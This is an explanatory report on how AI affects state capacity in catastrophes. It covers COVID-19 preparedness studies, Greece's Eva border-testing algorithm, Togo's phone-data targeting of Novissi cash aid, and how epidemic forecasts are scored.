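# How AI affects governments' capacity to prevent and respond to global catastrophes

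## What is state capacity, and why does it matter for global catastrophes?

Governments do much of the work of preparing for and managing pandemics, large disasters and nuclear crises. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as forecasting floods and epidemics, finding damaged buildings in satellite images, deciding who should receive emergency payments, and linking records across agencies. These uses could strengthen state capacity by making government faster and better informed. They may also weaken it by making states dependent on their suppliers, opening new routes for fraud and false information, and eroding skills that officials will need when the software fails.

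### State capacity and its parts

State capacity is "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals", as Jennifer Pahlka, a fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, defines it in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024). She focuses on the gap between adopting a policy and carrying it out. In her account, the United States Congress passed much-needed laws on COVID-19 and green infrastructure, but the government only partly carried them out. The definition doesn't depend on whether the goals are wise, so a government with high capacity can also carry out a bad policy efficiently.

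In an emergency, state capacity has roughly four parts. A government needs information, such as how many people are ill, which roads are flooded, or whether a radar signal is a missile. It needs administration to turn decisions into payments, deliveries and inspections. It needs specialist expertise to tell good forecasts from bad ones and to work out what to do when the existing plan does not fit the situation. And it needs public trust, or at least compliance, because a quarantine order achieves little if most people ignore it. Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another, so an accurate epidemic forecast is of little use to a ministry where nobody can interpret it.

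Pahlka thinks expertise is the part of state capacity that American government most lacks in digital matters. She writes that lawyers, compliance officers and oversight bodies far outnumber the people who understand both the government's systems and what technology could do for them, and that procedures become more rigid as they pass down the hierarchy.

State capacity is difficult to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025), a proposal for rating how well countries could withstand harm from advanced AI, suggests using tax revenue as a share of national income, control of territory and the impartiality of public services as indicators. They are sensible proxies, but they change slowly and for many reasons. A forecasting tool could save thousands of lives without changing any of these indicators, so evidence about AI's effect has to come mostly from how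 particular systems perform in particular emergencies.

### The kinds of AI

AI here covers several technologies, which affect different parts of state capacity. The one in routine government use the longest is machine learning, or its forerunners. Machine learning software learns patterns from examples and uses them to predict or classify new cases. It can estimate from records which households are poor or where a river will flood, and it can find collapsed buildings in images or read handwriting. Pahlka notes that the US Postal Service has used a form of AI to read addresses since the 1960s. Language models, which are trained on text, can write, summarise, answer questions and carry out tasks, and this is much closer to officials' ordinary desk work.

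Data platforms, a less obvious member of the group, join records from many organisations so that officials can view and act on them together. Vendors often sell these products as AI, although most of the benefit may come from joining the records, with little prediction involved. If a health ministry allocates ventilators better because it can see every hospital's stock on one screen, the improvement is only weak evidence that machine learning helps.

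### Catastrophes, risk factors and the three layers of defence

A global catastrophe is an event that does very serious harm across much of the world, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Poor state capacity can let a smaller crisis grow into a catastrophe, though it usually doesn't cause the initial crisis. For example, after a virus jumps from animals to humans, a health ministry that is slow to count cases can let an outbreak become a pandemic.

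In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the chance of catastrophe without itself being the cause of one, and a security factor if it lowers that chance. His leading example of a risk factor is tension or war between great powers. Ord applies the terms to existential catastrophes, which would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, but they work equally well for less severe ones. Weak state capacity is a risk factor, and strong capacity is usually a security factor. AI could be either, depending on how it affects the state that adopts it.

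For a more exact account of where capacity enters, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops one that has started from reaching global scale, and includes mitigation work done in advance. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. For any given risk they write the probability of extinction as a product,

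p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, given that it has begun, and e the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global. For catastrophes that humanity would survive, a looser version is more useful:

P(onset) × P(response fails, given onset) × P(no recovery, given both).

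Because the terms multiply, halving any one halves the total. How much an absolute improvement lowers p depends on the other layers, so cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by only 0.1 × g × e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise looking for the term that a given budget can halve the most times. A term close to 1 is usually a poor target. Once a large asteroid has struck, hardly anything can keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or securing food supplies for afterwards. Since the easy improvements in any layer run out, a large enough budget should be split among all three.

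AI could raise or lower each term. For onset, Gandhi and colleagues mention AI-assisted screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which might stop an attacker from making a pathogen. But AI could also make onset more likely. *Defence in Depth* includes a scenario in which a malfunctioning early-warning system starts a nuclear war, and an AI component could cause this in a new way by misreading a signal.

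Most of the claims for AI in government concern responding to catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list properties that help a spreading threat outrun the response: it makes cooperation harder, it goes unrecognised for a long time, or it moves either very fast or over generations. These correspond fairly closely to the parts of state capacity. Trust sustains cooperation, information helps a government recognise the threat sooner, and administration determines how soon it can act on what it knows. In an epidemic that grows exponentially, saving a few days at the start can matter far more than saving them later. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn against a response that the crisis itself can disable, such as keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. An emergency service that cannot work without its AI supplier has the same weakness.

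The third term, resilience, has attracted the fewest claims. AI might help a damaged state ration food or restore services. It might equally add to specialisation and interdependence, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say can gradually weaken resilience. The survivors of a very large catastrophe may have neither data centres nor the staff who once did AI's work by hand.

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the one before, but a single measure can change more than one of them, and the paper does not model these interactions. Its example is a travel restriction that slows a pandemic but also slows the research that would have produced a treatment. This limitation matters for AI because a single system used for surveillance, logistics and recovery could improve all three layers when it works well and weaken all three when it fails. Engineers call the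 second case a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component or a cause.

One crisis can also make another more likely. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway. The collision was possible only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs, and the congestion had blocked the normal taxiing routes. The attack was a risk factor for the collision, though the attackers had no part in it.

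### What COVID-19 showed about capacity

If state capacity is a security factor, countries with more of it should have had fewer deaths from COVID-19. Researchers can test this using the Global Health Security Index, a rating of countries' preparedness for outbreaks that was published in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness.

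In the first comparisons, countries that the index rated as better prepared seemed to be doing worse. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and deaths per head was +0.52, on a scale from −1 to +1. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, which means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head, as the index's designers would have expected.

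Part of the early paradox came from counting, because a state that tests widely and registers deaths properly reports more cases and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that countries with more effective governments had more complete data. Trust in health workers was also associated with better data, but trust in government was not. Good data can therefore make a capable state look like a failing one, and judging an AI surveillance tool by the number of cases it finds can mislead in the same way.

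Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both this distortion and the effect of age. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. For each country, they calculated the ratio of these deaths to the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. The index had no clear relation to excess mortality without the age adjustment (r = 0.11), but higher scores went with lower mortality once deaths were adjusted for age (r = −0.39). After allowing for national income, each five extra points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower. Government effectiveness, one item within the risk environment, correlated more strongly with lower mortality than the whole index did (r = −0.60).

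These figures should be discounted somewhat. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score but came 41st among 57 high-income countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the best performers, but they are islands that could control their borders more easily than most countries. The team also had a stake in the outcome, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index, was among the institutions behind the study, according to the GHS Index website. Ledesma and colleagues themselves report the most damaging check. When they replaced mortality estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the overall index was no longer associated with deaths, and only the risk environment category was still associated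 with lower mortality.

Differences in wealth also complicate the link between index scores and deaths. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only countries with unbroken monthly death records, 59 in all, so its figures depend less on modelling, but its sample tilts towards richer countries. Across the whole group, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation was weaker and in most years no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general institutional strength than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

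Both studies link better detection, the area in which AI has most to offer, to lower mortality. Jang and colleagues found that early detection and the risk environment were the only categories significantly associated with excess mortality in 2021. Ledesma and colleagues found that better detection was associated with lower mortality after adjusting for income. Within that category, laboratory capacity and the ability to investigate individual cases were also associated with lower mortality, but real-time surveillance and reporting had no clear association. This may be because the indicator records whether a country has a surveillance system but captures little about how well the country used it. The result is still a reason not to assume that faster data alone saves lives.

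Studies disagree on whether countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer COVID‑19 deaths. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19 Responses* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no significant association (one study is counted twice because its result reversed after 2021). Many of these studies used crude death counts, so this tally overstates the case against the index. The review's main criticisms are that the index relies on publicly available data and takes no account of political leadership.

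The most cited alternative explanation is trust. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues examined 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first adjusted infection rates for conditions largely outside a government's control, such as season, altitude, population density and income. They also adjusted the share of infected people who died for age and underlying health, among other things. They then tested both outcomes against 28 measures of preparedness, health care, governance and society, one at a time and with a strict threshold for significance. The Global Health Security Index, the World Health Organization's own preparedness assessment and government effectiveness had no meaningful association with either outcome. The finding on government effectiveness contradicts the later result of Ledesma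 and colleagues, although the two teams used estimates from the same institute and measured different outcomes.

Higher trust was associated with fewer infections, though not with a lower death rate among the infected. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). For trust between people, the figure is 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Both calculations assume that trust caused the difference, which the study's design cannot establish. Low trust between people tends to accompany inequality and corruption, and because the study tested one measure at a time, it cannot separate their effects. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

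The study's results have two further weaknesses. First, the infection figures are modelled estimates, and some are very uncertain. The estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. Second, the study doesn't fully explain how trust would reduce infections. Trust was associated with higher vaccination in richer countries, but the link between trust and infections was already present in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available. Trusting populations would be expected to have stayed at home more during that period, yet the study found a significant link with reduced movement only for low corruption. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) provides some support from within a single country, where differences between national statistics matter less. It found lower mortality where social trust was higher.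 Like the cross-country study, it suggests that income inequality may be part of the explanation.

General qualities of a state and its society, such as effective government and trust, probably mattered in COVID-19, while formal preparedness on its own is a poor guide to results. This matters for AI because most government AI systems add to information or administration, and a gain there could be cancelled if the same system made people less willing to cooperate.

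### What would have happened otherwise

All of these comparisons are between countries, so they cannot show what any one tool contributed. Measuring that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the tool. Officials would usually have used last year's method, a simpler statistical rule, a telephone survey or their own judgement, and the AI system's contribution is only the difference between its results and theirs. The same test applies to harm. A platform that fails for a day during a flood has weakened the state only if the arrangement it replaced would have kept working.

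This approach is difficult in practice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining a society's vulnerability as the harm it would suffer with no meaningful response, but decided that this was precise but too hard to apply. More evidence is available on individual systems. Researchers have sometimes run a randomised trial, tested the new method against the old one on the same cases, or compared places that received a system with similar places that did not. Without such a study, a supplier's figures for alerts sent or records processed show that officials used the system, but not whether anyone benefited.

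## Did machine learning help governments direct tests and aid during COVID-19?

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. That autumn, Togo used machine learning to choose which people in its poorest districts would receive emergency cash from a programme called Novissi. Greece had too few tests for everyone, Togo had too little money, and both had poor information about who should get them. Other governments tried to predict epidemics and hospital demand, or bought data platforms to manage vaccines and hospital supplies. The decisions in Greece and Togo were narrower and easier to evaluate, because researchers could estimate what a simpler rule would have done with the same resources.

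### Estimating risk at the Greek border

Greece wanted to reopen to tourists before it could test them all. The laboratory machines for PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, had a waiting list of three to six months, and the authorities doubted the accuracy of rapid tests. Greece had enough tests for about 17% of arrivals, and at first it planned to pick travellers at random.

In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, the system Greece used for border testing at all 40 of its points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. Eva used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own decisions. At least a day before arrival, each household submitted a form giving its country and region of origin, the travellers' age groups and sexes, and where and when they would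 enter Greece. Eva selected travellers for testing, laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used those results in later selections.

Risk was hard to estimate from so few positive tests. According to official figures on the Greek website Knowledge Bridges, 171,138 tests between 1 and 26 July, when an earlier version of the system was in use, found 344 cases, or about two per thousand. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta note in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that travellers came from more than 17,000 regions. Many regions therefore supplied only a handful of results.

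Eva first reduced the number of groups by sorting travellers into types once a week. It did this with LASSO regression, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. By default a type was a country, but a region could become its own type if its travellers had recently tested positive unusually often. Travellers gave their age and sex on the form, but Eva never used them to define types that summer.

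It then estimated each type's prevalence every day from the previous 14 days of results, using empirical Bayes. This method starts with an estimate based on many types together, then adjusts it for each type, giving that type's own results more weight the more tests it has. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.2% and carries as much weight as 1,000 tests. If one of 20 travellers from a small region tests positive, the raw rate is 5%, but the combined estimate is 3 positives in 1,020 tests, or about 0.3%. It would therefore take a run of cases, rather than a single one, to divert hundreds of tests to that region.

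### Using information and gathering it

Each day, Eva had to choose the number of tests, T, for each type of traveller at each point of entry. It aimed to maximise the expected sum of T × R over the season, where R is the type's true prevalence, without exceeding the local supply of tests or the number of arrivals. But R is unknown and changes over time. If all the tests go to the types that look riskiest today, the system soon has no recent data on the others. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation (using what is known) and exploration (gathering new information).

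Suppose that 10,000 travellers arrive in a day and 1,700 tests are available. Type A has 2,000 travellers, of whom 0.6% are infected, and type B has 8,000, of whom 0.1% are infected, for a total of 20 infections. Random testing finds 3.4 of them on average. Giving every test to type A finds 1,700 × 0.006 = 10.2, three times as many. Giving a fifth of the tests to type B provides information about that group, but finds about 8.2 cases in A and 0.3 in B. The total of 8.5 is 1.7 fewer a day than testing only type A.

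Now suppose that prevalence in B rises to 0.8%. Officials who test only A would still find 10.2 cases a day and notice nothing unusual, although 64 infected people of type B would be entering the country daily. If they ran 340 tests a day in B, a week's results would include about 19 positives instead of the usual two or three. They could then move all the tests to B and find 13.6 cases a day, 3.4 more than in A. Each day of this would make up for the cases missed during two days of exploration. Exploration is therefore worthwhile when such rises are fairly common and last long enough to act on.

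Eva gave each type of traveller a score based on the Gittins index, a tool from probability theory, rather than reserving a fixed share of tests for exploration. The score rose with both the estimated prevalence and the uncertainty about it, so a type with a moderate but poorly known prevalence could outrank one with a slightly higher, well-known prevalence. Because results took up to two days, Eva treated pending tests as though they had already come back at the expected rate. This lowered the uncertainty, and so the score, which kept Eva from sending test after test to the same uncertain type while earlier samples were still in the laboratory. Bastani and colleagues chose this index over other methods partly because a dashboard could show officials the reason for testing apparently low-risk travellers, which they might otherwise think wasteful.

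### How much Eva added

Another policy would have tested different people, so the number of cases it would have found can only be estimated. Bastani and colleagues did this by inverse propensity weighting. They weighted each infected traveller whom Eva found by the chance that the other policy would have tested that person, divided by the chance that Eva would. If Eva tested half of the travellers of one type and found 10 cases, a policy testing a fifth of them would have found about 4 (10 × 0.2/0.5). The method does not require a model of how the virus spreads, but it works only if Eva gave every type of traveller some chance of a test, so Eva's exploration also made the evaluation possible.

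With Eva, Greece found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms in the peak season of August and September as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In October the ratio fell to about 1.36. Fewer tourists were arriving by then, so Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%, and targeting matters less as a country can test a larger share of arrivals.

Random testing is a weak baseline for judging Eva, because other European countries were already using published data to set their border rules. For a fairer comparison, Bastani and colleagues also simulated policies that tested travellers in proportion to their home country's reported cases per head, deaths per head, or share of tests that were positive. Eva detected 1.25 to 1.45 times as many cases as these policies in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. The October gains are within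 the margin of error.

Countries' published figures were a poor guide to the risk among their travellers. The researchers trained several models on two weeks of each country's figures to predict whether more than 0.5% of its travellers were infected, according to Eva's estimates. The models scored between 0.504 and 0.523 for accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose only to 0.622 when the model also adjusted for differences between countries. Published case counts typically lagged behind infections among travellers by nine days. People who flew to Greece that summer were also probably younger, richer and more willing to take risks than those tested in their home countries.

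By the same estimates, policies based on the public data would still have found roughly 30% to 50% more cases than random testing. This result may differ from that of the prediction exercise because the exercise tested whether the data could identify high-risk countries, while the policies only had to shift tests towards somewhat riskier travellers. The field evaluation also did not compare Eva with a simple rule applied to Greece's own results, such as testing in proportion to each country's positive rate at the border over the past fortnight. Without that comparison, no one can tell how much of Eva's advantage came from the algorithm and how much from Greece collecting its own data.

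Officials also used Eva's estimates as early warnings about particular countries and, partly on that basis, required a negative test before travel from ten of them. Bastani and colleagues calculate that acting early kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva detected in the peak season. But the requirement also cut non-essential travel from a listed country by about 39%.

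These results concern infections found at the border, and no one has measured how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece. Randomly testing 18% of arrivals would find roughly 18% of the infected ones, so a system that finds 1.85 times as many would find about a third. *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece*, from Exemplars in Global Health, reports about 40%. Either way, most infected travellers without symptoms got through, and Greece went back into lockdown at the end of the tourist season. The designers evaluated their own system, and several of them sat on the government's COVID-19 task force. They published their code and aggregated data, but outsiders need the government's permission to see the detailed records.

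### Finding the rural poor in Togo

Togo had even less information to work with when it launched Novissi, a cash aid programme, on 8 April 2020, about a month after its first cases. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had not collected data on wealth. It did have a voter roll, updated in late 2019, on which people had stated their occupation. It used the roll to pay about US$20 a month to informal workers around Lomé, the capital, who had lost work in the lockdown. The original rule of selecting people by occupation suited that purpose but would have done badly at finding the poorest people in the countryside.

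Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped the government extend the programme. They started with public wealth estimates for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square, which other researchers had produced by applying machine learning to satellite images. They averaged these estimates, weighted by population, to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government decided to focus on the poorest 100.

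To find the poorest people within those cantons, they used metadata on patterns of phone use from Togo's two mobile operators. The national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone in September 2020. An algorithm learned from their answers which patterns of phone use were associated with poverty, then estimated the daily consumption of every other subscriber in the area. The budget covered the poorest 29%, whose estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day.

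The main measure of success is the exclusion error, the share of people who should receive help but whom the system judges ineligible. Aiken and colleagues calculated it for the actual rural programme and for a hypothetical nationwide one, each aimed at the poorest 29%:

| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
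| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending first | 68% | 60% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poverty scorecard, needing a full registry | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test, needing a full registry | no data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the algorithm found 47 of every 100 people it was meant to reach, so it still missed more than half. A lottery would have found 30, and the best feasible alternative 41. Nationwide, giving the money to farm workers would have worked slightly better than using the algorithm. Aiken and colleagues conclude that phone data help most when people live in similar places and do similar work, because occupation and address then reveal little about who is poorest.

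The rural figures may overstate how well the algorithm performed compared with other methods, because it was trained to predict the same measure of poverty that the researchers used to evaluate them. Consumption is too complicated to measure in a short phone call, so the researchers used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from more easily observed facts about a household. The formula captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

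A full social registry would have allowed much better targeting. In the nationwide simulation, the two methods that require one had exclusion errors of 37% and 40%, compared with 50% for the phone data. A real registry would do somewhat worse because its records go out of date. But Togo didn't have one and could not have sent interviewers to every household during a pandemic. Machine learning partly made up for this gap in state capacity.

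Phone data also become less useful with age. When the phone records or the model were about 18 months old, precision (the share of chosen recipients who really were among the poorest) fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly cancelled the gain over choosing by district. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the situation in which it is used. A government must therefore keep the model up to date between emergencies or be able to run a new survey quickly when one comes.

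Many poor people never reached the stage at which the algorithm would have scored them. In 2018 and 2019, only about half of people in rural areas owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). Recipients also needed a voter card, which about 87% of adults had. Roughly 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. These groups overlap, so multiplying the percentages would exaggerate the loss. Still, the 53% exclusion error applies only to phone subscribers, so the programme must have missed a larger share of all poor people. The finding that the algorithm did not wrongly exclude women more often than men is also limited to households with phones. People could share a phone, but a woman without easy access to one was less likely to apply at all.

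### What the money achieved

Better targeting is useful only if the payments help. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, tested whether they did in a randomised trial among 49,083 people who had registered and qualified for the rural programme. One group of 27,673 received five monthly payments of $13 to $15.50 between November 2020 and May 2021. The other 21,410 received the same total later and did not know it was coming. Interviewers surveyed 9,511 people from both groups in May 2021, before the later payments began.

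The payments raised food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04. These effects were statistically significant but small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Effects on other outcomes, such as access to health care, were too small to distinguish from zero. The payments were also small, and cash programmes elsewhere during the pandemic had effects of a similar size.

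The trial shows that the cash helped, but it provides little evidence about the value of machine learning, because the algorithm had selected both groups. Measuring that value would require comparing them with people selected by another method. Aiken and colleagues also tried to detect the benefits using phone records instead of a survey, and could not. The records distinguished richer from poorer people fairly well, but did not show whether someone had recently begun to eat better. This matters for disaster relief because governments often need to find people whose situation has just worsened, and they may not be the people who were poorest beforehand.

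### What the two states had to supply

Both systems depended on things the state had built or could organise quickly. Eva needed the entry form, a central database, and enough computing power to send every household its instructions within five minutes of midnight. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) also lists 32 laboratories, 120 teams of doctors and nurses, and couriers who collected samples from remote islands twice a day. If results had come back a week late, Eva would have had data only on travellers from the week before.

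Some of the largest gains needed no machine learning. Eva's designers persuaded officials to let laboratories mix samples from five travellers, test the mixture, and retest the travellers individually only if the mixture was positive. This technique dates from 1943. When two people in a thousand are infected, it takes about 0.21 laboratory tests per person, so the same machines can handle more than four times as many travellers. That increase is larger than the gain from Eva's targeting, although pooling saves no time for the people taking the swabs.

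Togo's government paid about half a million people in and around Lomé through Novissi before it used machine learning. It relied on the voter roll, a registration menu that worked on basic phones, and the mobile operators' payment systems. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a case study from a research network that helped fund the work, puts the total at roughly 820,000 recipients, including about 138,500 from the machine-learning phase. Most of Novissi's reach and speed therefore came from digital payments and an up-to-date list of adults. The rural expansion also needed outside money from the American charity GiveDirectly, which financed and distributed those transfers, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (2021).

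Much of the expertise also came from outside government. Eva began when Kimon Drakopoulos, a professor at the University of Southern California, emailed the Greek prime minister to offer help and within hours was invited to meet, as Greek Travel Pages recounts in *Covid-19 Computer Algorithm Called Eva May Have Saved Lives in Greece* (2021). He and his colleagues worked for free, met the government's COVID-19 committee twice a week, and consulted lawyers about which personal details the form could ask for. The meetings helped officials understand the system well enough to trust it. In Togo, the academics came mainly from American universities and worked with the government, the statistics institute and GiveDirectly. Both governments used this help well, but a state cannot count on outside experts offering help when it needs them.

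This informality weakened accountability. In November 2020 Ένωση Πληροφορικών Ελλάδας, an association of Greek informatics professionals, complained in *SARS-CoV-2* (2020) that the government had started using Eva without publishing a technical description or testing it on real Greek data, and that the ministries had not answered its questions. Drakopoulos replied that his team had proposed the project on its own initiative, without a tender, and that there was nothing similar to compare it with. The government could hardly have tested Eva on real arrivals before the borders reopened, but it could have published a description of the method and the results of the simulations run beforehand. The full evaluation came only after the season, too late for outsiders to correct any mistakes that summer.

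### Whether the systems lasted or spread

Greece did not use Eva for long. The country's entry rules of May 2021, described in Greek Travel Pages' *Greece Opens to Tourists* (2021), still named Eva as the system for choosing whom to test. But one of its researchers told the AI newsletter The Batch, for *Who Needs a Covid Test?*, that the authorities stopped using it once vaccines and tests became plentiful, and that visitors then had to show proof of vaccination or a negative test. That was reasonable, since Eva's value came from the scarcity of tests. The team made its code freely available for other countries to adapt, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, but the designers' later account of the project mentions no country that did. If a new virus caused another shortage of tests, a government could reuse the method, but it would have to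 rebuild the supply of forms, samples and results it depends on.

Novissi has had more influence. Its platform is now a central part of a $29 million World Bank project to build a permanent safety net in Togo, according to J-PAL. A government programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reached about 280,000 people with a broader set of digital methods, and GiveDirectly used its own version of the approach for about 50,000 of them. GiveDirectly has also used it for 22,000 households in Bangladesh. In a 2025 pilot with 12,800 households in Mzuzu, Malawi, digital targeting reportedly cut delivery time from nine months to three and a half and operating costs by 40%. The time and cost figures are for a project by an organisation that promotes the method, and they do not come from a randomised comparison.

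Cost may affect where the approach spreads more than accuracy does. J-PAL reports later research finding that household surveys choose recipients more accurately in small programmes, while phone data offer better value when a government must assess very large numbers of people. Surveys often cost $10 to $50 per household. If a programme has to screen about three households for each one it pays, as the 29% threshold in rural Togo implies, surveys would cost roughly $35 to $170 per recipient. The rural Novissi payments were only about $70 each, so a government could easily spend more on surveys than on aid. A less accurate method that costs almost nothing per extra person can leave more money for recipients.

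## Can AI forecast epidemics well enough to guide policy?

Eva and Novissi estimated who was infected or poor at the time. An epidemic forecast has to estimate an epidemic's future course, which depends partly on what people and governments do in the meantime. Models can now predict hospital admissions for influenza and COVID-19 a few weeks ahead with useful accuracy. They are much less reliable when an epidemic is about to start growing or shrinking, which is when officials have the most decisions to make.

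### What officials need and how the models work

A hospital manager who may have to hire nurses or postpone operations needs to know how many patients will arrive over the next few weeks. A minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know whether infections are about to surge and how much difference closing schools would make. Estimating that difference requires comparing what would happen with schools open and with schools closed, when only one of these will happen. Automated scanning of news reports helps with the earlier task of detecting an outbreak, and it picked up the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan at the end of December 2019.

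Mechanistic models represent how a disease spreads. The simplest divide the population into people who can catch it, people who have it and people who have recovered, and calculate how many move between the groups each day. An epidemic grows when R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, is above 1. If R is 1.4, a measure that prevents 40% of infectious contacts would lower it to 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the epidemic would shrink. A mechanistic model can therefore estimate the effect of a measure that no government has tried, but the estimate will be wrong if the assumed 40% is wrong.

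Statistical models, including machine learning models, base their forecasts on patterns in past data and don't need a theory of how a disease spreads. They often predict the next few weeks well but are little help in estimating the effect of a policy that is absent from their data. Many models use both past patterns and a theory of transmission. An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, often by taking the median. If three models predict 80, 100 and 300 hospital admissions, the median is 100, so the one extreme forecast has little effect.

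### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give ranges as well as a best guess. A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual figure 95% of the time, but a forecaster could achieve that with intervals too wide to be of any use. Epidemiologists therefore use the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to apply to epidemics. It penalises both wide intervals and misses. Suppose an interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

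IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast, m:

WIS = [0.5 × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over the K intervals] / (K + 0.5).

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 admissions, but one gives an 80% interval of 80 to 120 and the other gives one of 95 to 105. With a single 80% interval, α is 0.2 and K is 1. If 110 patients arrive, the narrow interval misses by 5, so its interval score is 10 + 10 × 5 = 60. The WIS is then (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 60) / 1.5 = 7.3.

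| Patients who arrive | WIS, interval 80–120 | WIS, interval 95–105 |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 110 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 150 | 39.3 | 47.3 |

A confident forecaster scores better than a less confident one when the guess is nearly right and worse otherwise. The score is in the same units as the forecast, so a 10% error worsens it far more in California than in Vermont. To make results comparable, researchers often score the logarithms of the counts or divide a model's score by that of a baseline that assumes the coming weeks will resemble the last one.

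Neither adjustment accounts for how the forecast will be used. An error of 50 patients matters little to a hospital with 200 empty beds but a great deal to one that is full. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a version of the score that includes a threshold for usefulness that depends on the decision at hand.

### The record from COVID-19

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, many teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes were known, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

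*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The ensemble had the best overall score, with 39% less error than the baseline. Nine of the other 26 models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was rarely among the worst. Machine learning had no obvious advantage. UMass-MechBayes, a mechanistic model, had 37% less error than the baseline, while GT-DeepCOVID, a deep-learning model, had 25% less.

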